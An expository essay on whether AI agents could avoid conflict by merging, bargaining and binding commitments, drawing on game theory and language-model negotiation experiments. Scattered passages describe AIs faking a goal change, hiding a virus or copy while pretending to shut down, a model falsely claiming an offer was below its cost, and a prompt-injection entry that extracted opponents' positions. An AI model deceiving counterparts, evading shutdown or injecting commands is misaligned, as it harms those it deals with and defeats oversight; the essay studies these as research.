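Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI on LessWrong, argues that AIs could probably coordinate in this way much more easily than humans can. Dai thinks coordination is hard for humans mostly because their values differ, and that two AIs could remove those differences by adopting the same compromise between their values, which humans can't do. A commenter replied that noble families often arranged marriages for much the same purpose.

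Dai also has a broader argument. AI designers, or competition between AIs, will produce far more kinds of mind than biological evolution did. Some of those minds will be much better at coordinating than humans are, and they are likely to spread because coordinating well is a competitive advantage.

The economist Robin Hanson finds the claim implausible on its face, and points out that agents with identical values can still coordinate badly. Others doubt that an AI would have a utility function it could hand over, since its goals might be hard to separate from the rest of its neural network. Dai answers that AIs whose goals were easy to separate could merge and would outcompete the others. But this assumes that such AIs would be nearly as capable as the others, which nobody has shown. Another objection is that software can copy itself and hide almost anywhere, so an AI that broke an agreement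 might be harder to punish than a human.

Dai also sees an awkward consequence for AI safety. An AI that lets humans shut it down or change its goals apparently couldn't merge with one that doesn't, because their successor couldn't both allow this and refuse it. Whether two AIs could merge may therefore depend on what their designers wanted from them.

### When one side will later be strong enough to break the deal

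Merging addresses the commitment problem. Suppose A and B have 100 units to divide in each of two periods. The winner of a war in the first period gets everything in both periods, while the winner of a war in the second gets only the second period's units. Each side would lose 10 units by fighting either war. A has an 80 per cent chance of winning in the first period, but B is growing fast, so A's chance will be only 20 per cent in the second.

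If A attacks immediately, it expects 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 units and B expects 30. Both would rather have a deal that gives A 160 units over the two periods and B 40. But A can get at most 100 units in the first period, so B would have to hand over the other 60 in the second. By then B could expect 70 from a war, so it would concede no more than 30. A can therefore count on at most 130 units from peace, which is less than the 150 it expects from attacking, so it attacks even though neither side is uncertain about anything.

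B would bind itself if it could. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that the rising side would like to give a guarantee and the declining side would like to accept it, but both know the guarantee will be worthless once the balance of power has shifted.

A slower decline in A's chance of winning would not cause war. A needs 50 units in the second period to match what it expects from attacking now, and B will concede that much as long as A still has at least a 40 per cent chance of winning. Powell shows that large, rapid shifts in power cause war in several situations that look different, including disputes over something that makes its owner stronger, such as the Golan Heights, and cases where striking first gives an advantage. Leventoğlu and Slantchev explain that a side with this advantage must either attack or let it pass to its opponent.

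If A and B merged in the first period, the successor could devote 160 of the 200 units to A's goals and 40 to B's. Each side would do 10 units better than by fighting, and in the second period there would be no separate B to demand more.

### Does a gradual transfer escape the problem?

The agents still have to complete the merger without either one being better off attacking at some point along the way. Suppose each holds 50 of the 100 units at stake, war reduces each side's payoff by 20, and a side's chance of winning equals its share of the resources in the fight. Each expects 50 units from the merger.

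First imagine that the successor can't fight until the merger is complete, so that whoever wins a war also takes what the successor holds. If A hands over $s$ units before B has handed over anything, B can attack a weakened A. This is worthwhile for B if

$$100 \times \frac{50}{100-s} - 20 > 50,$$

which means that $s$ is more than about 28.6. Smaller instalments are safe at this stage. But as the agents run down their resources, the instalments have to shrink too. When each has 10 units left, B can exploit any payment above 5.7. And whichever agent hands over its last unit first is defenceless. A gradual transfer to a passive successor can therefore get close to a merger, but it can't finish.

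This changes if the successor can fight and sides with whichever agent keeps to the agreement. After A's first transfer, B would face both A and the successor, which still have 50 units between them, so B would expect only 30 from attacking. B's chances fall further once it has made its own transfer, and keep falling as the successor grows. This fits a claim from the LessWrong exchange that the agents could design the process so that any deviation helps the other side.

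Merging works only if power can be handed over in small pieces. If A's strength lies in one secret method or one decisive weapon, A has to give it up all at once, and that is the kind of sudden shift in power that leads to war.

The merger also has to happen quickly enough. In the two-period example, it doesn't have to be complete by the second period, but by then B must have given up enough to cut its chance of winning from 80 to 60 per cent. If that would take longer, A will attack at the start. Small, slow instalments protect the agents from cheating, but they may be too slow for a declining agent like A.

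A participant in the exchange noticed that the shutdown at the end looks dangerous, because one agent might only pretend to shut down. This matters little if the successor already has everything, but a lot if the agent has hidden weapons or a copy of itself, since inspecting the successor's code wouldn't reveal either.

### Changing goals without building a successor

The agents could also stay separate and each adopt the combined goals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a hypothetical alliance between an AI that wants only paperclips and another that wants only thumbtacks. To make the alliance last, both change their utility functions to give equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks.

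An AI would serve its old goals even better if it could fake the change. It might also change sincerely but first hide a virus that will later restore its old goals. After the change, the AI wouldn't want those goals back, so Miller and colleagues expect it to spend resources searching for traps its earlier self may have left. Other agents would trust the change less because such traps are possible.

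Even a sincere change of goals can go badly wrong. In the story, the two allies meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They accept, because by their shared standard the extra thumbtacks outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The first AI originally wanted only paperclips and now hates them, even though each of the two changes it agreed to looked like an improvement at the time.

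The AI could have protected itself by committing in advance to refuse any later change that would be worse by its original goals. But a partner has less reason to trust an AI the more its old goals control its new ones.

### Setting the weights

An agent's weight in the successor's utility function can differ from its share of the resources. If A and B both value every unit equally, a weight of 0.5 for A makes the successor indifferent between all splits, and a weight of 0.51 makes it give everything to A. A's share rises smoothly with its weight only if each extra unit is worth less than the one before. For example, if each agent's utility is the square root of its share, a weight of 0.6 gives A about 69 units out of 100.

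The weights also have no definite meaning until the agents fix a scale for their utilities. Multiplying all of A's utilities by ten doesn't change A's preferences, but it has the same effect on the successor's choices as multiplying A's weight by ten.

It is easier to choose an outcome first and work out the weights afterwards. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, shows that every efficient outcome has weights that produce it, if the successor can choose between plans at random. An outcome is efficient if neither agent can do better without the other doing worse. This is a weak requirement, since a successor that ignores B completely is efficient too. The outcome should at least give each agent more than its war payoff, which usually still leaves a wide range of outcomes to choose from.

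Two well-known rules pick a point in this range. John Nash's rule, from 1950, maximises the product of the two agents' gains over their war payoffs. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky's rule, from 1975, gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could gain if the other got only its war payoff.

When both agents value every unit equally, Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule both give each agent half of what avoiding war saves. The rules can disagree when one agent could gain more from a deal than the other. Suppose war would be worth nothing to either side, and B has no use for more than 50 of the 100 units. Nash's rule still gives each agent 50. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives A twice as much as B, about 67 units to 33, because A could have hoped for 100 units and B for only 50.

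Both answers are defensible. Nash's rule ignores options that nobody would have chosen, and B's limit only rules out splits that give B more than half. Defenders of the other rule can reply that B can't benefit from more than half, so giving it 50 satisfies it completely, while A gets only half of what it could use.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) compares these rules with two others. The utilitarian rule maximises the agents' total utility, and the egalitarian rule maximises the worse-off agent's gain. Both require the agents to measure their utilities on a common scale, and it is hard to see what scale would suit both paperclips and thumbtacks.

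In one game, two agents, A and B, each pick one of two options. If both pick the first, A gets 4 and B gets 1. If both pick the second, each gets 2. If they pick different options, neither gets anything.

| Rule | What the agents should do | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Always pick the first option | 4 | 1 |
| Egalitarian | Always pick the second option | 2 | 2 |
| Nash | Toss a fair coin to decide | 3 | 1.5 |
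| Kalai and Smorodinsky | Toss a fair coin to decide | 3 | 1.5 |

This game also shows why weights alone may not be enough. The coin toss is optimal only with weights of one third for A and two thirds for B, but then both options, and any mixture of them, score 2. So the successor would need a separate instruction to toss a coin.

### Fighting over what is fair

In step 7 of the LessWrong argument, the agents divide the stakes according to the predicted result of the war. This is a standard of fairness, and a rival may not share it. In the dispute over the data centre, the odds were even, and war would cost A 5 per cent of the stakes and B 40 per cent. Dividing by the odds gives A 50 per cent. Nash's rule gives A 67.5 per cent, because war would cost B more. If A insists on 67.5 per cent and B insists on an even split, they fight, even if they agree on every fact and know each other's values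 perfectly.

An agent might also adopt a stubborn standard on purpose. Miller and colleagues note that an AI that would hate to get less than 80 per cent of a sum can expect most opponents to give in, but two such AIs would get nothing if they bargained with each other.

Stastny and colleagues tested what happens when artificial agents have learned different standards for sharing gains. They trained agents separately, as two companies might, and then paired them to play games. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents usually cooperated. In games with several reasonable ways to share the gains, they did slightly worse if they had learned the same standard and much worse if they had learned different ones.

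The more complicated of these games takes place on a grid. Two players can collect a shared coin by stepping on it together, which benefits one more than the other, or one player can collect a coin of its own colour alone. Some agents aimed for the largest total payoff, and others also tried to limit inequality. On a scale where 1 is the best possible result by one of these standards, two agents aiming only for the total scored 0.82, and two that also tried to limit inequality scored 0.95. A mixed pair scored 0.12 in one assignment of roles and 0.92 with the roles reversed.

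The agents failed to cooperate partly because they mistook a different standard of fairness for cheating and punished it. Stastny and colleagues therefore built agents that could follow either standard and switched if the opponent seemed to be following the other one. Making one member of the failing pair flexible raised its score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which member.

But a flexible agent that meets a stubborn one ends up following the stubborn one's rules, so each agent would like the other to be the flexible one. The researchers argue that some of this trade-off remains even if the agents can talk to each other. The experiments are small, but the agents knew each other's payoffs exactly, so hidden information can't explain the failures.

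### Merging agents with different beliefs

The agents may also disagree about facts, perhaps because they started from different priors. The LessWrong exchange handles this with a trick known as "probability as caring". Suppose A thinks a coin has a 90 per cent chance of landing heads and B thinks 50 per cent. A will make the same choices as an agent that thinks heads and tails are equally likely but cares nine times as much about what happens after heads as after tails. A can therefore be described as sharing B's beliefs and differing only in its values, as step 4 of the argument requires.

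The trick fails for anything that one agent considers impossible, since no amount of caring can substitute for a probability of zero. Its defender suggested giving the other agent everything in those cases. The agents also need to know each other's utility functions to use the trick. It covers choices but not forecasts, because A still expects heads. One critic objected that relabeling something doesn't change what it is, just as calling a dog's tail a leg doesn't make it one.

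Describing the disagreement as a difference in values rather than beliefs doesn't make either side's demands any smaller. In the earlier example, A and B had different priors. A put its own chance of winning at 75 per cent and wanted at least 65 of the 100 units, while B put A's chance at 50 per cent and wanted at least 40. A would still want at least 65 if it believed the odds were even but cared three times as much about the cases where it would win.

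The new description does suggest a trade. If the agents can find out, without fighting, who would have won a war, they could agree to give everything to that agent. A expects 75 units from this bet and B expects 50, so both prefer it to war. Their disagreement about who would win, which ruled out every fixed split, makes the bet attractive.

Critch proves that efficient mergers generally work like this. The successor has to judge what is good for each agent by that agent's own beliefs. It must also shift weight towards whichever agent better predicted what the successor observes. If it observes $o$, to which A had given probability $P_A(o)$ and B had given $P_B(o)$, A's new weight is

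$$w' = \frac{w\,P_A(o)}{w\,P_A(o) + (1-w)\,P_B(o)}.$$

Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and A gives heads a probability of 90 per cent while B gives it 50 per cent. A's weight becomes 0.45/0.70, or 0.64, after heads and 0.05/0.30, or 0.17, after tails. By its own beliefs, each agent expects the toss to raise its weight from 0.50 to about 0.60 on average.

The formula has the same form as Bayesian updating, but as the successor learns which agent was right, it also gives that agent's goals more influence. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure the robot will see a red cake, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will see a green one. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever guessed the colour, each expects 27. No robot with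 fixed weights can give them both that much. Fixed weights are efficient if the two have the same beliefs, which is the case John Harsanyi's earlier theorem on combining utilities covers.

The weights can shift drastically. If the coin is tossed ten times and lands heads five times, A's weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.006. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) suggest that contracts with built-in bets could make negotiations more successful, provided that the parties are still willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. Once a merger is complete, the losing agent no longer exists to object, but during a gradual merger, an agent that had just lost most of its influence would have a strong reason to stop handing over resources.

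### Why the agents would still lie

Merging can make a deal last, but it doesn't make the agents honest while they negotiate the terms. In the data centre dispute, Nash's rule gives B 32.5 per cent. If B could convince A that it cared so much about the data centre that its losses from war would equal only 10 per cent of the stakes, the same rule would give it 47.5 per cent.

An agent can also gain by lying about its beliefs. Suppose Bob has secretly seen that the cake is green. If he tells Alice, she will change her mind and they will share the cake, which is worth 20 to him. If he presents his knowledge as a difference of opinion, he wins the bet and gets 30. Alice should therefore be as wary of Bob's willingness to bet as the players in the dice game were of an opponent's willingness to play. Critch's theorem avoids this problem by assuming that each agent knows the other's beliefs and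 has already taken them into account. Critch lists the incentive to misreport beliefs, goals and fallback options among the harder problems still to solve.

Without verification, the earlier results on bargaining procedures also apply to mergers, because a merger is a kind of settlement. In the hidden-strength example, a joint successor can't give both AIs 55 of the 100 units, just as an arbitrator can't.

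### Values that leave no acceptable split

Love of risk is less of an obstacle than it first appeared. In the earlier example, two agents that loved gambling each wanted at least 75 of the 100 units to stay at peace. No split can give both that much, but each values a coin toss for all 100 as highly as a sure 95. Powell argues that here, as with indivisible stakes, the real difficulty is getting the sides to keep such a deal. A successor could solve this by tossing the coin itself, since the loser would have nothing left to fight with.

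Agents with all-or-nothing goals have less reason to avoid war. Suppose each agent needs at least 60 of the 100 units to achieve its goal and cares about nothing else. At even odds, war gives each a 50 per cent chance of success, because the winner still has 80 units after losing 20. A coin toss gives them the same chance. It saves the 20 units, but neither agent has any use for them, so neither has a reason to prefer the toss. They would prefer the toss if war might leave the winner with fewer than 60 units, or if they had even a minor use for the surplus.

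With spite, one agent values the other's losses for their own sake. Suppose A minds each unit that B gains as much as losing $s_A$ units of its own, and B minds A's gains at the rate $s_B$. A will accept a deal only if its own gain over war is more than $s_A$ times B's gain, and B will accept only if the reverse holds with $s_B$. Some split satisfies both if and only if

$$s_A\,s_B < 1.$$

Even extreme spite therefore doesn't rule out a deal if only one agent is spiteful, because that agent can take almost everything that avoiding war saves. But if each agent minds the other's gains at least as much as its own losses, no split is acceptable to both.

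An AI might even acquire such values deliberately. Miller and colleagues quote computer scientist Steve Omohundro's suggestion that an AI could deter attackers by giving itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off. This is safer than general spite because it does no harm unless somebody attacks.

Merging can't help two agents this spiteful. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are both 1 and the weights are equal, the agents' goals cancel out and the successor doesn't care what happens. If both are above 1, the successor would prefer to destroy all 100 units. These agents don't consider the destruction in a war a waste, so the LessWrong argument fails at step 1.

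## What do experiments show about bargaining with hidden information?

The theory describes agents that never make mistakes, but experiments can show whether people and AI systems fail to agree for the reasons the theory gives. War is hard to reproduce in a laboratory, so most experimenters study milder disputes, in which two sides that fail to agree lose only the benefits of a deal.

### People with something to fight over

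Kai Quek's *Rationalist Experiments on War* uses laboratory games to separate Fearon's two explanations for war, private information and the commitment problem. Quek found that the commitment problem sharply increased conflict. Hiding information made no significant difference to conflict when power was about to shift. This supports the view that step 6 of the LessWrong argument, in which both agents bind themselves to a deal, is an obstacle. The experiment is weaker evidence that private information is harmless, because a coming shift in power may already give most pairs of players enough reason to fight.

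*Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) tested the theory that a mediator can prevent some wars just by controlling who learns what. Two people negotiated over how to share a resource. Each knew only their own strength, and the two strengths determined what both would get from a conflict. In one version, they sent each other unverifiable messages about their strength and then made demands. In the other, they sent such messages to a mediator, who recommended a settlement.

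People were more honest with the mediator, as the theory predicts. But they didn't reach peace more often, even when the mediator was a computer running the best possible procedure. Casella and colleagues explain that this procedure is very sensitive to small amounts of lying. People who departed from the theory lost little themselves but caused many more conflicts.

The mediator in the earlier example, who reduced the risk of war between two AIs to one in six, would have the same problem. A strong AI that was offered an even split expected exactly 50 units from fighting, no more than the split gave it, so it had no reason to refuse. If one ordinary AI in ten claims to be strong, the offer of an even split becomes slightly better evidence that the rival is ordinary, and a strong AI expects about 50.4 units from fighting. If strong AIs refuse every even split to gain that extra 0.4, war follows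 in about 40 per cent of disputes.

A bargaining procedure that works in theory can therefore fail when agents are only slightly dishonest. More capable agents might make fewer mistakes, but in the example it takes little to make a perfectly calculating agent refuse.

### Deals lost in the used-car trade

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether a failed negotiation was a mistake, because there may have been no price that suited both sides. According to VoxEU's *The losses from failed negotiations*, nearly all academic studies of real bargaining avoid this problem by assuming that bargaining is perfectly efficient.

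*The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (Larsen, 2021) studies about 265,000 negotiations in which American car dealers alternated offers after an auction, and estimates what the cars were worth to each side. Between 17 and 24 per cent of the pairs failed to trade although both sides could have gained. These failures lost between 12 and 23 per cent of the available gains, so they included deals where more than a little was at stake.

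Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem predicts some losses of this kind, since each dealer's valuation is private. But Larsen found that the dealers did worse than hidden valuations alone would require, so some of the failures must have come from the way they bargained. The theoretical minimum risk of war may therefore be too low as a forecast, because experienced professionals with money at stake didn't reach the equivalent minimum in their own trade.

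### What happens when language models learn each other's values?

AI agents already bargain on behalf of people. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic let its Claude models spend a week buying and selling things for about seventy people. The models closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total, but a count of completed deals can't show how many good deals they missed.

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had ten language models play three economic games, usually against another copy of the same model, and told each agent to maximise its own gains. The researchers set the agents' values, so they knew which deals were possible, and varied how much they told the agents about each other.

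| Game | Least information | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A buyer and a seller agree a price for one item | Own value or cost, and the range both come from | Also whether any price suits both | Both exact figures |
| Two agents exchange several resources | Own values | Also how the other ranks the resources | Also the other's exact values |
| Three buyers and three sellers each submit one price | Own value or cost | Also the order of buyers' values and sellers' costs | Everyone's exact figures |

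The first game is closest to the models of war in earlier sections. The seller's cost and the buyer's value each lay between 20 and 100, and the researchers used only pairs for which a deal was possible. The agents took turns proposing prices for up to two, four or six messages. In the last message, an agent could only accept or reject. Each model played 30 negotiations for each combination of message limit and information level.

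More information could make agents considerably more likely to agree. With a limit of four messages, GPT-5.1 agents agreed in 21 of 30 negotiations (70 per cent) with coarse information and 28 of 30 (93.3 per cent) with full information. With six messages, agreement between Grok 4.7 agents rose from 80 to 100 per cent. These results fit the idea behind steps 2 to 4 of the LessWrong argument, that agents agree more easily when no information is hidden.

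The agreements also became much less equal. Erdogan and colleagues score a deal that gives the seller a fraction $x$ of the gains as $4x(1-x)$, so an even split scores 1, a 70–30 split scores 0.84 and a 94–6 split scores about 0.23. GPT-5.1's average score among completed deals fell from 0.84 to 0.24, and Grok 4.7's fell from 0.89 to 0.17.

Most of the gains went to the agent that moved first. When there were only two messages, one agent made a single offer and the other accepted or rejected it, as in Fearon's demand model, where a fully informed side offers the least its opponent will accept. GPT-5.1 sellers who made the offer took 68.8 per cent of the gains with coarse information and 97.3 per cent with full information. When the buyer made the offer, the seller's share was 27.4 per cent with coarse information and 0.4 per cent with full information.

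An agent that expects this treatment has a strong reason to keep its values secret, which shows why agents might not take step 2 and choose to reveal what they know. The experiment doesn't test that step, because the researchers gave the agents true information about each other whether or not the other side wanted to share it. Longer conversations reduced the problem for several models. With full information, the average score for Claude Opus 5.5's deals rose from 0.24 with two messages to 0.92 with six. Grok 4.7 sellers still took 98.7 per cent of the gains when they went first.

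### When knowing more destroys value

In the game with three buyers and three sellers, nine of the ten models did worse with full information than with coarse information. Claude Opus 5.5 agents realised 94.6 per cent of the possible gains with coarse information but only 64.1 per cent with full information. Grok 4.7 fell from 97.4 to 62.1 per cent.

The game ranked buyers from the highest bid down and sellers from the lowest asking price up, then matched them in that order. A matched pair traded only if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. Suppose an item is worth 90 to the buyer and costs the seller 30. If both know this, the seller may ask for 75 and the buyer may offer only 45, so they miss a joint gain of 60. With full information, every model asked for more above its costs when selling, and nine models offered further below their values when buying. In markets where even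 the least valuable worthwhile trade offered large gains, nine models completed fewer trades with full information.

These losses are a problem for step 7 of the LessWrong argument, in which agents that agree on the facts divide the stakes peacefully. The agents in the experiment had all the relevant facts and lost deals because each tried to take too much. Each could submit only one price and couldn't revise it, which increased the losses. But two AIs that could attack at any moment might not have time to revise their demands either.

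The results were more mixed in the resource game, where the agents had to find a good exchange as well as divide the gains. With two resources, full information reduced GPT-6 Sol's total gains from 97.7 to 90.8 per cent of the maximum but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1 to 85.6 per cent. With full information, GPT-6 Sol agents more often replaced an offer with one that was better for themselves but worse overall. With ten resources, good exchanges were harder to find, and full information helped nine of the ten models.

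Longer conversations also helped, especially when the agents knew only their own values. In that case, going from two to twelve messages raised GPT-5.1's gains by 30.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 points when the agents had full information. This is consistent with Fearon's proof that talk is useless in his demand model, because the two sides in that model can only divide a fixed amount, whereas in the resource game both can gain by explaining what they want.

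In a further test with four models, another copy of the same model acted as a mediator and tried to maximise the two agents' total gains. When Erdogan and colleagues gave the mediator both agents' exact values, it came close to the maximum, but the agents had no chance to mislead it. The human mediation experiment was harder in this respect, because participants could mislead the mediator.

### Did the models lie?

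At least one AI seller has lied about its cost in a negotiation. The seller, Claude Sonnet 5, had a cost of 22.4, and the buyer, GPT-5.1, valued the item at 26.6. Neither knew the other's figure, and they had a limit of six messages. When the buyer offered 25, the seller replied that this was below its cost. In its private explanation, the seller noted that 25 would bring a profit of 2.6 but that it "should push higher". The buyer inferred that the seller's cost was probably somewhat above 25 and made a final offer of 26. The seller rejected that as below cost too, so they missed a deal that would have gained them a combined 4.2.

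The theory predicts the first part of this exchange, since a seller gains by exaggerating its cost if the buyer believes it, just as an ordinary agent gains by claiming to be strong. The theory doesn't predict the seller's last rejection, which gave up a certain profit of 3.6 with no further chance to negotiate. Erdogan and colleagues don't report how often the models lied, and they caution that this example doesn't prove that the seller intended to deceive or that its false claim changed the buyer's behaviour.

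Some odd behaviour was clearly error rather than strategy. Claude Sonnet 5 agents tried to accept offers that would have left them worse off than no deal in 13 of the 180 negotiations where they lacked full information. In 11 of these cases, the agent recommended rejecting the offer in its own explanation. The software blocked these deals, but a mistake like this could start a war as easily as a calculated gamble could.

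A rival may also be able to extract a secret without waiting for the other side to reveal it. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a tournament in which 253 people wrote instructions for AI negotiators. The negotiators all ran on GPT-4o-mini. They took part in about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a lease or a job offer, and could walk away from any of them.

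The entry that won the most for itself used prompt injection, which means hiding commands in a message so that the other model obeys them. It got its opponents to reveal their bargaining positions, then pushed for terms close to the worst they would accept. Its opponents rated it among the worst 4 per cent of agents to deal with. The best entry overall guarded against such attacks, planned carefully before each negotiation, and reached agreement 81 per cent of the time.

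Agents with friendlier instructions generally reached more deals than more domineering agents but got less from each one, which is the risk-return trade-off again. The tournament is less useful for judging how much private information matters, because Vaccaro and colleagues didn't vary what the agents knew about each other. GPT-4o-mini is also much weaker than current models, which may be harder to trick.

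### Reading the other agent's program

An agent that could read the program controlling its rival wouldn't have to rely on what the rival told it. Step 3 of the LessWrong argument and conditional commitments both depend on this kind of check. In an early test in 2013, programs in a tournament received each other's source code before playing a game. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysing the code proved so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code.

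Language models do better at predicting from a program's code whether it will cooperate. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models 239 programs for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time after the researchers removed the comments and replaced revealing class names. Its accuracy fell only to 84.2 per cent when they scrambled every name in the code.

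Even so, the best model was wrong about one program in eight, and the task was easier than predicting how a rival would act toward the agent reading its code. The models were also less accurate with programs that used randomness. This is a difficulty for the programs that DiGiovanni and Clifton propose, which need randomness to avoid simulating each other forever.

In a second experiment, agents built on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other and rewrote them after seeing their opponent's previous version. Some had instructions to deceive the other side when this would help. They included misleading features in their code but didn't score much better than their opponents. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a population in which successful types of agent multiply, both cooperative and deceptive types could persist in the prisoner's dilemma. In a more complicated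 game, agents that simply maximised their payoffs took over, so seeing each other's code made cooperation possible but didn't guarantee it.

It is possible to be certain how very simple programs will act when paired with each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) examines eight such programs, including one that always cooperates and one that always defects. Its library contains a computer-checked proof of the outcome of every pairing. People wrote some of these proofs, and an AI agent built on Claude models produced others.

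A neural network is much harder to read. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a network's strategy consists of millions of numbers that another agent can't interpret. The researchers instead had language models write strategies as ordinary code and revise them in response to the other side's code. This worked in several coordination games and in a task where agents gather food together, but agents in such games have little reason to mislead each other.

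None of these experiments with programs includes private information about values or strength. Both sides know what each outcome is worth to the other, so the experiments test whether an agent can predict its rival's behaviour, but not whether it can learn its rival's values.

### Agents that can bind themselves

In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tested step 6 with agents that learn by trial and error. In each round, every agent proposes what it will do, sees all the proposals, and then decides whether to commit to them. If every agent commits, the proposals become binding. Otherwise, the agents all act freely.

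Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both propose to cooperate and then commit to it, each gets 3, but if one refuses to commit, the other is free to defect too and the one who refused gets 1. Proposing defection doesn't help either, because the other player won't commit to that. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, although it wouldn't be without the commitments.

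Zhu and colleagues report that their agents learned faster and earned more than agents trained by several other methods, including ones that used contracts or a mediator. The agents didn't have to show each other their code, unlike those in the theory of conditional disclosure. These results are encouraging, but the game enforced every commitment, and all the agents saw the same state of the world. The experiment shows that self-interested agents can learn to use a way of binding themselves if they are given one, but leaves open whether two rival AIs could create one.

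### Losing a deal is not war

When agents in these language model experiments fail to agree, they usually only miss out on a gain. A seller who rejects every offer still has the item, and the buyer can't take it by force. In a war, an agent can lose what it already has, and it can't avoid this by walking away, because the other side may attack.

Hidden information also works differently in a sale than in a war. If a sale falls through, the seller keeps an item whose value to it doesn't depend on anything the buyer knows, but what an agent gets from war may depend on its rival's hidden strength. Revealing information can therefore have different effects. A buyer who learns the seller's cost can demand a better price, but the seller is no worse off than before if they don't reach a deal. An agent that reveals a secret weapon may lose a war it would otherwise have won.

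Quek's and Casella's experiments come closer to war, but they tested people. None of the language model studies described here both gives agents private information about their strength and lets either agent start a destructive fight, let alone also gives them a way to prove claims or make binding promises. These studies therefore don't test the central claim about AI systems, that capable agents would reveal what matters, verify it and settle.

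Researchers could test this by having two models play the earlier hidden-strength example, with each side losing 10 units if they fight. Without a way to verify claims, rational agents would fight at least a quarter of the time. Letting the models prove their strength and make binding commitments should make peace possible.

If the models fought less than a quarter of the time without verification, they might be more honest than the theory assumes, perhaps because their developers trained them to be. The experimenters could check this by counting how often ordinary agents claimed to be strong. They would also need to test whether the models stayed honest after learning that they could gain by bluffing.

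## Would AI systems be better placed than states to avoid war?

AI systems look better suited to peace than states in two ways. Two AI systems could inspect copies of each other to see whether each would keep its word in a crisis, which nobody can do with a government. They could also build a joint successor to carry out their treaty, whereas governments struggle to bind their successors, who can repeal a law or leave a treaty.

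*AGI and Lock-in*, from the research organisation Forethought, similarly argues that AI systems could eventually do everything an institution needs to survive, and might serve its purposes far more reliably than the people it relies on today, whose goals often differ from its own. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities about as broad as a human's.) If such systems carried out a treaty, it wouldn't depend on generals obeying orders or voters staying patient. But Forethought also warns that humanity currently knows less about predicting and controlling advanced AI than about predicting and controlling people, so AI systems don't have this advantage yet. Whoever controls the servers could also take minutes to replace the program that made a promise.

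### Which causes of war would remain?

*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) examines the idea that AI systems capable of fighting a terrible war would also be capable of avoiding it. The main part of the analysis is Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, which calls a conflict costly if every agent involved would have preferred some other outcome. This depends on how things turned out, so a sensible gamble can still end in a costly conflict, for example when an agent makes a low offer to an opponent that turns out to be strong. Clifton concedes that the definition doesn't pick out especially bad conflicts. A settlement that wastes 1 unit out of 100 counts as costly, and so does a war that destroys 40.

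For agents that maximise their expected utility, Clifton lists six causes of costly conflict:

| Cause | Do proof and binding promises remove it? |
|---|---|
| Private information that the agents can't or won't disclose | Yes, if they can disclose it on agreed conditions |
| Inability to commit to a peaceful deal | Yes |
| Indivisible stakes and no way to draw lots | Only if the agents also find a way to draw lots |
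| Settling into a wasteful equilibrium when a better one exists | No |
| Incompatible commitments and similar failures to coordinate | No |
| Fear that the other side punishes cooperation | No |

Clifton argues informally that the list is complete, apart from a few implausible cases. Adam Kalai and colleagues proved in 2010 that if agents have no private information, can make conditional commitments and can use a joint lottery, any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone is an equilibrium. So if every equilibrium is inefficient, the agents must have private information, or be unable to make such commitments or use such a lottery. If an efficient equilibrium exists, they can end up in a wasteful conflict only by failing to reach it, which Clifton thinks is much more likely to happen through incompatible commitments than in the other two ways.

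Binding promises can create this danger in the earlier case, where two AIs each expect 30 of the 100 units from war. If neither can bind itself, they split the stakes evenly. Suppose instead that each must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to bind itself to accept nothing less than 69. If only one does, the other takes the remaining 31, which is slightly better than war, but if both do, they fight.

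An AI that stays flexible gets 50 if the other does too and 31 if the other binds itself. An AI that binds itself gets 69 if the other stays flexible and 30 if both bind themselves. It therefore does better to bind itself unless it is more than 95 per cent sure that the other will do the same. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each binds itself 95 per cent of the time, and they fight in about 90 per cent of disputes. Two other equilibria are peaceful because one AI binds itself and the other gives way, but each AI would rather be the one that binds itself.

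Clifton warns that making AI systems slightly better at commitment could increase the losses from conflict, because agents may make more threats when their threats are more credible. This could happen even if perfect commitment and disclosure would remove the problems they address. One partial remedy is to give each commitment a fallback, so that if two commitments conflict, the agents try another bargaining procedure. If both AIs in the example had an even split as their fallback, they could both commit and still get 50 each. This works only if they have adopted the same fallback.

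Another proposal is to give an AI a surrogate goal. Developers would design the AI to respond to a threat of something harmless, such as simulating clouds, exactly as it would to a threat against what its overseers value. If the other side carried out the harmless threat, it would do no real damage.

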